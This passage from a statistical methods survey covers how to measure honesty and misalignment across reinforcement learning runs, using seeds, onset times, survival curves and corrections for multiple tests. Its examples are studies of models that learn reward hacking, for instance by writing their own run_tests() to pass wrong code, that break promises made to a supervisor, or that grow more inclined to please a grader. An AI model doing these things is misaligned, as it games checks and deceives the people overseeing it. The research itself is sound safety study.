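| Ratio 1.25 | 66 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 39 |

If we stopped both runs at step 40, we would conclude that both rewards destroy honesty, because the training curves up to that point show almost no sign that one run will recover. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 65% to 7% at a ratio of 1.25 but was back up to 49% after 200 steps.

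The greedy scores probably exaggerate the dip. A score of 0% means that the most probable verdict was "correct" for every buggy function, but some of the answers sampled in training must still have been "buggy", because the reward can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Scoring sampled answers might have shown whether the behaviour was rare or had disappeared.

To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone, which removes the influence of correct ones. The dip disappeared, and at step 10 the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy.

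The honesty score alone misses this kind of error. At a ratio of 3, the coding model ended up labelling 93% of buggy functions as buggy but only 45% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% before training. The score does capture something besides ability, though. A simple classifier fitted to the two-level model's internal activations before reinforcement learning could still largely distinguish the two kinds of puzzle in ten collapsed runs, so those models still represented a distinction that they had stopped reporting.

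The models are also small, at 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the longest runs last 200 steps. Every Python recipe has one seed. The threshold applies where the reward adds a fixed amount for an unchecked claim, and nobody has shown that a broad score for honesty or harm-avoidance has a similar threshold. The feedback may apply more widely, since wherever a model must sample a behaviour to learn it, that behaviour can disappear or become common.

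### When the average describes no run

If runs fall into two clusters, their mean mixes two quantities. Let q be the share of runs in the higher cluster, H that cluster's average score and L the average of the lower one. Then

mean = q × H + (1 − q) × L

variance between runs = q(1 − q) × (H − L)² + average variance within the clusters

If half the runs score 80% on honesty and half score zero, the mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 40 points, although no run scores near 40%. Suppose a new setting raises the mean to 56%. It may be that 70% of runs now stay honest instead of 50%, with the scores in each group unchanged, or that half the runs still collapse, but only to 32% instead of zero. Someone deciding whether to use the setting would want to know which of these happened.

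Larger sets of runs have shown such clusters for abilities, though not in reinforcement learning. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model new random weights 80 times and continued pretraining each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The share of successful runs changed with the data, so comparing two single runs could have shown a sudden leap, a gentle rise or no change.

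A split can be an artefact of scoring, because the cut-off in greedy decoding can turn a modest difference between two runs into a large one. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much probability each version gave to the right answers, which involves no cut-off. The two clusters remained, and a statistical test for more than one peak confirmed them. No test could confirm clusters from only two or three runs, so the only sensible option there is to plot each run. Randomising whole layers also disturbs a model more than changing a seed does, so the study gives little evidence about how often ordinary reruns split.

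### The same change at different times

Runs that end in the same place can get there after very different numbers of training steps. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report the largest collection of repeated reinforcement learning runs on this question, with 325 runs of 33 recipes. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems in settings with a deliberate loophole. In the main setting, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function's code. A model can write its own run_tests() that passes any solution, and so get the full reward for a wrong one.

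They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. This measures behavior during training on the problems that the reward covers, not honesty in general, and a model that games its unit tests need not become dishonest elsewhere. In the runs by Golechha and colleagues, models learned to cheat quite consistently but became misaligned less consistently.

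Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes. They split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average error was 23.5%, so the median onset of five runs only roughly predicts the median of five more with the same recipe.

Even that figure understates the error, because one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50%, so the most likely explanation is that most of this recipe's runs never reached 50% and tied at the final step. Without this recipe, the average error is 26.9%, with errors from 9% to 45% across the other seven. If onsets follow a normal distribution, an average error of 26.9% between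 medians of five runs implies that single runs have a standard deviation of around 45% of the typical onset. For a recipe whose typical onset is step 100, onsets at steps 60 and 140 would both be unremarkable.

Some of this spread is expected when the model has to find an exploit by chance before the reward can reinforce it. Suppose each training step has a 2% chance of producing this discovery. The average wait is then 50 steps, with a standard deviation of about 50. The real onsets vary less than that, perhaps because the exploit takes a more consistent time to go from first discovery to half of all answers. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem can make the onset earlier, which fits this explanation because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up early.

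The order of the problems also has a large effect on when the exploit begins. Deng and colleagues treat the order as part of the recipe, so it can't explain the differences among ten runs of one recipe. When they compared recipes with different orders, the exploit began 96.6% later on average under four orders chosen to delay it than under four ordinary ones. In many other studies, including Bottman and Oblomkov's, the seed sets the order, so runs may differ in timing because of the order, which SimHack holds fixed across runs of one recipe.

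SimHack is a simulator whose predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. It tracks how likely each problem is to draw a correct answer, an exploit or something else, and learns from reference runs how each sampled answer shifts those probabilities. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then simulated 100 runs of each new recipe for the larger model. Its advantage mostly reflects how noisy five runs are, since the median of enough real runs would be more accurate than the simulator's prediction. The simulator was barely better than the real runs at predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach onset, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and a cautious developer would care most about those early runs.

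The same run could have different onsets of reward hacking under different definitions. *SimHack* uses a fixed cut-off of 50%, whereas *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the point where the reward from a biased judge keeps climbing while an unbiased reward stalls or falls. A run can also cross a cut-off too early by chance. By default, each step in *SimHack* samples 256 answers, 16 to each of 16 problems, so a batch with several easily exploited problems could put a run above the cut-off for a single step. Requiring two or three consecutive steps above the cut-off would guard against this.

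A first crossing also doesn't mean that the change will last. In one run by Golechha and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat and then stopped. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, seed 4 at a ratio of 0.95 twice fell below 50% honesty and recovered. Reports of runs like these should include the final state and the number of crossings as well as the onset.

### How to summarise runs that jump

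Suppose a researcher trains five runs of one recipe and tests each every 20 steps. All five start out 90% honest, but four later drop abruptly to 10% while the fifth stays at 90%.

| Step | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run B | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
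| Run E | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 90 | 74 | 58 | 42 | 26 | 26 |

No individual run declines steadily or ever scores between 10% and 90%, but the average falls by a steady 16 points per test between steps 20 and 100, which makes the loss of honesty look gradual. Error bars are misleading too, since the usual 95% interval for the mean at step 80, based on five runs, extends from below zero to 96%.

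Comparing two recipes at one fixed step is equally misleading. Suppose a second recipe's runs make the same drops 20 steps later, again with one run that doesn't drop. At step 80 its average is 58%, so it seems 16 points more honest than the first recipe. By step 120 both averages are 26%. The recipes differ in how soon honesty fails, but a comparison at step 80 alone makes this look like a difference in how honest the models are.

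A better report starts with a graph that shows each run as its own line. It then gives the share of runs that changed, here four of five by step 120, and the median time of the change, here 80 steps. Since the tests are 20 steps apart, a drop first seen at step 80 could have happened at any point between steps 60 and 80. To show the shape of the change, the researcher can align the runs by onset before averaging them, which in this example would show an abrupt fall. That average leaves out when the changes happened, so the report has to give the onsets separately.

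We know only that Run E had not changed by step 120, which makes it what statisticians call a right-censored observation. Recording its onset as 120, as *SimHack* does with runs that never reach the cut-off, does not affect the median as long as more than half of the runs changed, but it makes the average onset too early. Treating the run as permanently honest would be equally unjustified. No exploit appeared in two of the settings in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and the paper suggests that the model might have needed many more steps to find one.

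The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to computer programs that researchers stopped before they had finished solving a problem. At each step where some run changes, the estimator multiplies the current share of unchanged runs by

1 − (runs that change at this step / runs still under observation and unchanged just before it)

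Suppose a hardware fault had ended run C at step 70, while it was still honest. Run A's drop at step 40 leaves 4/5, or 80%, of runs honest. Run B's drop at step 60 multiplies this by 3/4, which gives 60%. Run C is no longer counted after step 70, so only D and E remain under observation when run D drops at step 100, and the share halves to 30%. Ignoring run C would have given 25%, and counting it as a run that stayed honest would have given 40%.

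The area under this curve up to a chosen step is the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps before a run changes, counting only up to that step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how long agents wait before making a claim that ends their episode. For the five runs with the hardware fault, it is 86 of 120 steps. Unlike a median, it can be calculated even when fewer than half of the runs change, so it is convenient for comparing a risky recipe with a fairly safe one.

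Both estimates assume that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close it was to changing, as with a hardware fault. If a researcher instead ends runs as soon as the model's honesty starts to slip, the runs removed from the count are the ones most likely to have changed next, and the recipe will look safer than it is.

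## Comparing checkpoints within a single run

Estimating survival curves or the spread between runs requires several runs, and many researchers have only one. A large reinforcement learning run is expensive, so a developer may save twenty checkpoints from it and never repeat it. With enough questions and answers, a paired comparison of two checkpoints can show almost beyond doubt that the model is less honest at step 1,000 than at step 100. Finding out whether honesty would also decline in a second run requires doing that run, because adding more questions only makes the estimate for the first run more precise.

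### Why twenty checkpoints are not twenty observations

Each checkpoint builds on the weights of the one before:

weights at step t = weights at step t − 1 + update at step t

If an unlucky batch at step 200 makes the model slightly less candid, the checkpoints at steps 300 and 400 will also be less candid unless later updates reverse the change. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore resemble each other partly because the same chance events affected them. They are also usually scored on the same test questions by the same judge.

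Suppose neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, which fades by the same factor with each further checkpoint. For estimating their average, n checkpoints are then worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. Twenty checkpoints count as about seven if ρ is 0.5, and as two or three if it is 0.8.

Correlation between checkpoints can also produce convincing trends. Suppose a model's honesty takes a random step up or down between checkpoints, with no tendency to rise, fall or return to its starting level. A standard test for a linear trend, which assumes independent errors, would find a significant trend in about 70% of such runs with 20 checkpoints. The model's honesty would have changed in those runs, but a second run would be as likely to trend the other way, so the trend isn't evidence that training tends to push honesty in that direction.

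Averaging checkpoints doesn't always make scores steadier over a run. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats each pretraining checkpoint as a point on a smooth path plus random noise, and averages the weights of the last few checkpoints to get closer to the path. If the noise in nearby checkpoints is independent, averaging N of them divides its variance by N. The paper measures steadiness with Kendall's tau, the share of checkpoint pairs where the later one scores higher minus the share where it scores lower. Averaging four checkpoints at a time raised tau from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

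Some of the gain comes from the method itself. If successive merged models share three of their four checkpoints, their scores will be similar regardless of how training changes the model. Both tests also measure ability, which should rise during pretraining, but we have no reason to expect honesty to rise steadily. For disposition, averaging scores seems safer than averaging weights, because a merged model may behave unlike any of its sources.

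### Can fluctuation within a run replace extra seeds?

If a score fluctuates a lot late in one run, it may also vary widely between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining in *Signal and Noise*. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and scored them on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. For each test, they divided the standard deviation of the scores from a run's final checkpoints by the average score. They compared this with the spread between runs, after averaging each run's last 20 checkpoints to smooth out the fluctuations.

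Tests whose scores fluctuated more over the final checkpoints also tended to have more noise from the initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from the data order (R² = 0.86). An R² of 1 would mean that all the tests lie exactly on a straight line. Heineman and colleagues use fluctuation over the final checkpoints as their standard measure of noise because it requires no extra training.

The correlation between seed noise and checkpoint noise shows which tests are noisy, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If seeds differed by exactly three times as much as neighbouring checkpoints on every test, R² would be 1, but using checkpoint noise to estimate seed noise would give an answer three times too small. Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because short tests make both measurements noisier and dividing by a low average score inflates both.

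The method is untested for disposition scores in reinforcement learning, and Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle results give reason for caution. For their four seeds at a ratio of 0.95, the standard deviations of each run's last three honesty scores were 2.5, 6.5, 5.7 and 21.5 points, while the final scores of the four runs had a standard deviation of 8 points. An estimate of the variation between seeds based on a single run could therefore have been far too low, as with the first run, or far too high, as with the fourth.

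Three checkpoints are very few, but adding more would not help if scores cluster at different levels across seeds. A run whose honesty score falls to zero and stays there shows no variation between checkpoints, even if another seed would have ended at 80%. Variation between checkpoints works best as a stand-in for variation between seeds when every run fluctuates around the same plateau, which a researcher with only one run can't check. Large fluctuations late in training are a good reason to distrust a small gap between two runs, but a steady score is much weaker evidence that another seed would produce a similar result.

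Averaging the last few scores is still worthwhile. Heineman and colleagues measured how often small models rank two pretraining datasets in the same order as larger models do. Averaging the final checkpoints of both the small and larger models raised this rate from 68.9% to 71.3% when datasets were ranked by their average score on all 30 tests. They also recommend using 20 checkpoints to estimate how much scores fluctuate, because estimates from subsets of 20 usually came within 20% of the value from all 30 checkpoints. But each subset contained two thirds of the full set, so the two values were bound to be close. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimate would be within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and correlation between checkpoints would make the estimate less accurate.

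### How a search for decline finds one

Suppose a model's true honesty stays at 92% throughout training, and each of 20 checkpoints answers 200 new questions. The lowest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 3.6 points, below the true value. A researcher who picked the lowest-scoring checkpoint after seeing the graph could therefore report a fall from 92% to about 88%, even though the model's true honesty never changed.

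*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models came to support, oppose or stay neutral on topics such as immigration. It covered supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, which included PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Checkpoints answered 50 questions per topic, five times each, and GPT-4o classified the answers. These stances don't measure honesty or harm-avoidance, but researchers could track scores for either in the same way.

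The study's "drift magnitude" is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage, two points that are fixed before anyone sees the curve. "Drift time" is the fraction of the stage that passes before the curve comes within the 95% interval of its highest or lowest point, which is known only after the stage ends. When a small Llama model was trained on real chat conversations, neutrality on immigration rose by 38 points with a drift time of 0.09, so the change was large and came early in the stage.

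Drift times were mostly short in the later preference training too, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the small changes there happened early. But a flat, noisy curve can also have a short drift time, because its first scores may already be within the interval around its extreme. Drift time is therefore informative only once the magnitude of the change has been shown to be real. Some of the changes were also not small. In one PPO result, support for climate action rose by 20 points, and few people who had set a margin beforehand would call that minimal.

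Testing many traits at many checkpoints makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five traits at ten checkpoints, there are 50 tests and the chance is 92%. Tests within a single run are correlated, which usually lowers these figures but makes false alarms harder to recognise. For example, if the starting model scores 94% by luck when its true rate is 92%, later checkpoints will appear to show a sustained loss even if the true rate stays the same.

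Measuring the starting model on more questions than each checkpoint reduces the risk of an unlucky baseline score. If k checkpoints are all compared with one starting model, a fixed budget of independent questions gives the most precise comparisons when the starting model gets √k times as many questions as each checkpoint, or four times as many for 16 checkpoints.

Stopping at the first sign of decline also makes false alarms more likely. If a researcher adds batches of questions to one comparison and tests after each batch at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five batches and 19% after ten. Some declines are temporary, and a researcher who ends the training run at the first significant fall won't see the recovery.

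Selection by ability is easier to miss because it doesn't involve looking at honesty. Suppose a team trains five runs, keeps the one with the best programming score and reports its honesty score. The best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in programming. If programming and honesty scores have a correlation of −0.5 across runs and honesty scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen run will on average score 1.7 points below the mean on honesty. If the correlation is positive, it will on average score above the mean. The team should at least publish the honesty scores of the four runs it discarded.

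### Rules to set before the run

The simplest protection is to specify the main comparison in advance, such as the starting model against the average of the last five checkpoints, on one disposition score. Researchers can still explore the rest of the curve, but they should retest a surprising dip in the middle on new questions, because effects found by searching usually shrink when retested.

A fitted trend uses every checkpoint instead of two. For n equally spaced checkpoints with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the total change along a fitted straight line is

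σ × √( 12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)) )

With 20 checkpoints, the standard error of the change estimated from the trend is 0.74σ, compared with 1.41σ for the difference between the first and last scores. If σ is 2 points, these standard errors are 1.5 and 2.8 points. Testing only the first and last checkpoints, with ten times as many questions each, would reduce evaluation noise even further for the same total number of questions. But the result would then depend on two checkpoints that may be atypical, while the trend averages out such variation.

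The formula needs adjusting when all checkpoints answer the same questions. A researcher can draw a new random sample of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, keep all the checkpoints' answers to each question together, and refit the line. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the slope depends on the choice of questions. The resulting interval applies only to this run's trend, rather than to the training recipe in general. A straight line fits an abrupt collapse or a dip poorly, so the graph should also show each checkpoint's score.

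Making several comparisons requires a stricter threshold for significance. Two standard corrections rank the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference.) Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the differences before that one count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts all differences up to that rank as significant.

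The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented set of eight tests. The other three are 0.20 or higher.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |

Five results are significant without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Holm. Holm limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, so it suits a claim that a particular trait declined. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, provided the tests are independent or have a suitable form of positive dependence. It suits a first screening of many traits that researchers will test again.

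The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applies this to nine models' published MMLU scores. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although all three were significant without it. In a training run, the count should include the traits, steps and question subsets that someone looked at and found uninteresting.

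Neither correction suits a researcher who wants to keep checking as data arrives. A researcher who fixes the number of checks in advance can use a stricter threshold for each one. With five equally spaced checks of one growing set of answers, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at every check keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

If the number of looks isn't fixed in advance, the researcher can treat the test as a series of fair bets. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and gives each new question to both the starting model and the current checkpoint. When only one of them answers dishonestly, the researcher multiplies the stake by 1.4 if it was the checkpoint and by 0.6 if it was the starting model. If the two are equally honest, each outcome is equally likely and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however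 often the researcher looks. The earlier split of 14 to 6 brings the stake to 5.2, which is below 20. Another 200 questions with the same split would bring it to 27 and justify an alarm. Every look needs new questions, and the researcher has to choose the multipliers before seeing the answers.

### When the score stays the same but its cause changes

All these methods compare how often a model is honest, but training can also change what its honesty depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capability, with no safety training. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

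They changed the belief by further training two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so that the model has no conduct to imitate.

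In early experiments, when the documents gave only one party's preference, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so the team couldn't tell from a change in behaviour whom the model was trying to please. Putting the two parties in conflict solves this problem. The team avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test.

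Each copy then took a programming test that could only be finished with an editing tool. To get access, the copy had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

| What the documents claim the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

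Whether the late checkpoint looks better or worse than the early one depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. A model that believes the grader rewards honesty breaks its promise less often late in training than early, while one that believes the opposite breaks it more than twice as often. An ordinary honesty test might mix scenarios, with 24% of them leading the model to believe that the grader wants the task finished. If beliefs from a scenario work like beliefs from the documents, the early and late checkpoints would each break 28% of their promises overall, and the graph would be flat even though the effect of the belief had grown almost fivefold.

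The gap between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate, since both were trained on documents about the same subjects. The rates don't measure how the original checkpoints behave. At the early checkpoint, training on either set of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its previous level, probably because both sets draw attention to honesty in general.

The error bars are 95% intervals based on about 300 answers per rate, and they reflect the sampling of answers from the trained copies. By the usual formula, the 62-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so sampling noise in the answers can't explain it. The intervals don't include variation from training another copy on the documents, writing new documents or repeating the reinforcement learning.

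Each rate comes from one trained copy of the model. To see how much that matters, Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller open model, using an earlier version of the method and measuring programming style instead of honesty. The five final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. With 200 to 245 answers each, sampling alone would produce a range of about six points, so the experiment detected no variation from retraining. But any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their documents, and the team calls the result a lower bound on the variation. Even if honesty rates varied between retrained copies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 62-point difference would still be three standard errors from zero.

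*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that the effect replicates on a second honesty test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. This shows that the effect isn't limited to promises about an editing tool, but the second test used the same trained copies and added no new run.

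In its larger experiment, the team used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. It trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, pairing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and also pairing those three with each other. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three rivals, and the calculated probability of a rise was 1.000 for each. Results were less uniform on individual tests, where the probability of a rise exceeded 0.95 in 27 of the 42 combinations of test and rival but was only 0.17 in one.

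Those probabilities also account only for noise in the answers. In one of the comparisons without the grader, the tendency to side with users over the EU law also rose, with a probability of 0.98, although the rise was small and the team had expected little change. Each average covers thousands of answers, so even a minor difference between two sets of trained copies can look almost certain. The case for a special effect of the grader therefore depends more on the larger size of its increases than on the probabilities.

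The late checkpoint may also make more use of the documents' content. On ten of the programming tests, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% mentioned that content at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. The grader's advantage still grew when the team kept only answers that recalled the documents correctly, but this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests. For programming style, the comparisons without the grader provide another check, since better recall should have widened those gaps too. The honesty experiment has no such check because its only comparison was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

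Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence of a rise during training comes from a single reinforcement learning run. Retraining the copies would show how reliable the 78-point gap is for this late checkpoint, but not how large a gap, if any, another run of the same recipe would end with.

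## The training run as the unit of evidence, and how many runs are needed

The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must repeat independently before a claim generalises. For a claim about a training recipe, that unit is the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a pretraining study, follows this rule, treating all of a run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run.

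### Counting answers as if they were runs

Suppose a researcher trains one model with recipe A and one with recipe B, and the two recipes have the same average effect on honesty. If runs of either recipe vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance difference between the two models' true scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. If both models answer the same 1,000 questions and disagree on 10%, the paired standard error is 1 point. The usual test at the 5% level will then show a significant difference in about 65% of such experiments, and in 88% with 10,000 questions.

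The test correctly shows that the two models differ, and more questions make the difference easier to detect. But with only one run of each recipe, it is a mistake to count 1,000 answers as 1,000 pieces of evidence about the recipes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error pseudoreplication. A farmer would make the same mistake by fertilising one of two fields, measuring a thousand plants in each, and crediting the fertiliser with a difference that may come from the soil.

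### What more runs, questions and answers each buy

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a variance formula for reinforcement learning agents that are all tested on the same maps. It carries over to disposition scores. With R runs, Q questions shared by all of them, and K answers to each question from each final model,

variance of the average change = A/R + B/Q + C/(R × Q) + D/(R × Q × K)

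| Term | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| A/R | The true change differs between runs | More runs |
| B/Q | Some questions change more than others in every run | More questions |
| C/(R × Q) | Each run has its own weak spots | More runs or more questions |
| D/(R × Q × K) | A model answers the same question differently on different occasions | More of anything |

The formula treats the starting model's score on each question as known. If that score is estimated from only a few answers, its noise adds a fifth term. More runs don't reduce this term, because every run's change is measured from the same starting score.

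With one run, the first term is the whole run-to-run variance. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points, the standard error can't fall below 3 points, even with unlimited questions and answers. The next table uses invented variances of A = 3², B = 20², C = 15² and D = 25², in squared percentage points.

| Runs | Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
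| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1.1 |

Three of these designs use 2,000 answers, and the one that spreads them over ten runs is by far the most precise. With ten runs and 200 questions, B/Q makes up 60% of the variance, so the next improvement should come from adding new questions.

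The B term drops out if the claim covers only the questions in the test, but it matters a lot if the claim is wider. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of small network to fetch an object in a grid world and found that estimating the difference between them to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for the test maps alone and 178 for maps in general.

Two experiments show how little extra testing of each run can reduce the variance between runs, though neither concerns honesty. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 5-point gap in success takes 43 seeds if each run is tested once, and still takes 36 if each is tested three times. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured the ratio of its error rate on the worst-served accent to that on the best-served one. Testing on nearly four times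 as many recordings made the interval due to sampling recordings nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

More testing helps more when each run gets a yes-or-no verdict. In the grid world, replaying the same checkpoints changed the verdict on whether the network had learned the task in 8 of 30 runs. Testing each run three times halved the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs, from 93 to 46. Researchers who count "collapsed" runs should therefore test each run enough to be sure of its label.

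### Nine runs analysed in two ways

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give the clearest example of the difference this makes. In repeated reinforcement learning runs, they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating earned the reward, and then measured misconduct. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations. A sentence in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this. Jose and Stastny tested whether teaching the model this idea beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, would give the same protection.

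The misalignment score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of ten measures. Eight are ratings of simulated conversations, and the other two are rates of misconduct in the Frame Colleague scenario and in a monitor-disruption test, with 100 samples each. Conditions without the documents had five reinforcement learning runs each, and conditions with them had four.

For the error bars in their main chart, Jose and Stastny pooled the evaluation samples from all the runs in a condition and resampled them. Those bars show how precisely they measured these particular models, but can understate the variation between runs, as they point out in an appendix. There they reduce each run to one score and repeat the analysis. The four cheating models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five trained without the documents or the protective sentence scored between 0.25 and 0.36.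 The ranges don't overlap (p = 0.008), so the documents seem to have made the misalignment worse.

The ranges alone imply that the averages differ by between 0.08 and 0.23. They also suggest that the standard deviation between runs is about 9 points with the documents and 5 points without, including some evaluation noise. Both estimates are higher than the 2 to 4 points typical of the other broad scores for ethical conduct, and they come from more reinforcement learning runs than the earlier estimates did.

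However, the four runs seem to start from a single document-trained model. They are good evidence about reinforcement learning from that model, but they don't show how much the outcome would vary if Jose and Stastny repeated the document training. For a claim about document training in general, each replication has to repeat both the document training and the reinforcement learning. In the study by Chang and colleagues, most of the variation between models with the same data recipe came from the earlier stage of training.

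### How low the p-value can go

The p-value of 0.008 comes from a permutation test. If the documents made no difference, the labels "with documents" and "without documents" would be arbitrary, and any four of the nine scores could equally well have carried the first label. The number of ways to choose four runs from nine is

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 126

The test computes the difference between the group averages for all 126 arrangements and counts how many differences are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Here only the real arrangement qualifies, so p = 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with four runs against five. When Jose and Stastny left out the monitor test, two arrangements qualified and p rose to 0.016.

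When the groups are equal in size, swapping all the labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction. In a two-sided permutation test, at least two arrangements therefore produce a difference as large as the observed one, which doubles the smallest possible p-value.

| Runs in each group | Arrangements | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
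| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A comparison of three training runs per recipe can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold, even if one recipe always produces honest models and the other never does. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the smallest possible p-value further. *LigHTS*, a laboratory study of hydrogels, notes that with four samples per group, Holm's correction for two comparisons can push that minimum above 0.05.

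A t-test has no such floor, but its smaller p-values depend on the assumption that run scores are normally distributed, which can't be confirmed with three runs. A p-value at the floor also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Jose and Stastny would have obtained the same 0.008 if the lowest score with the documents had been 0.90 instead of 0.37.

### What research on games and simulated robots found

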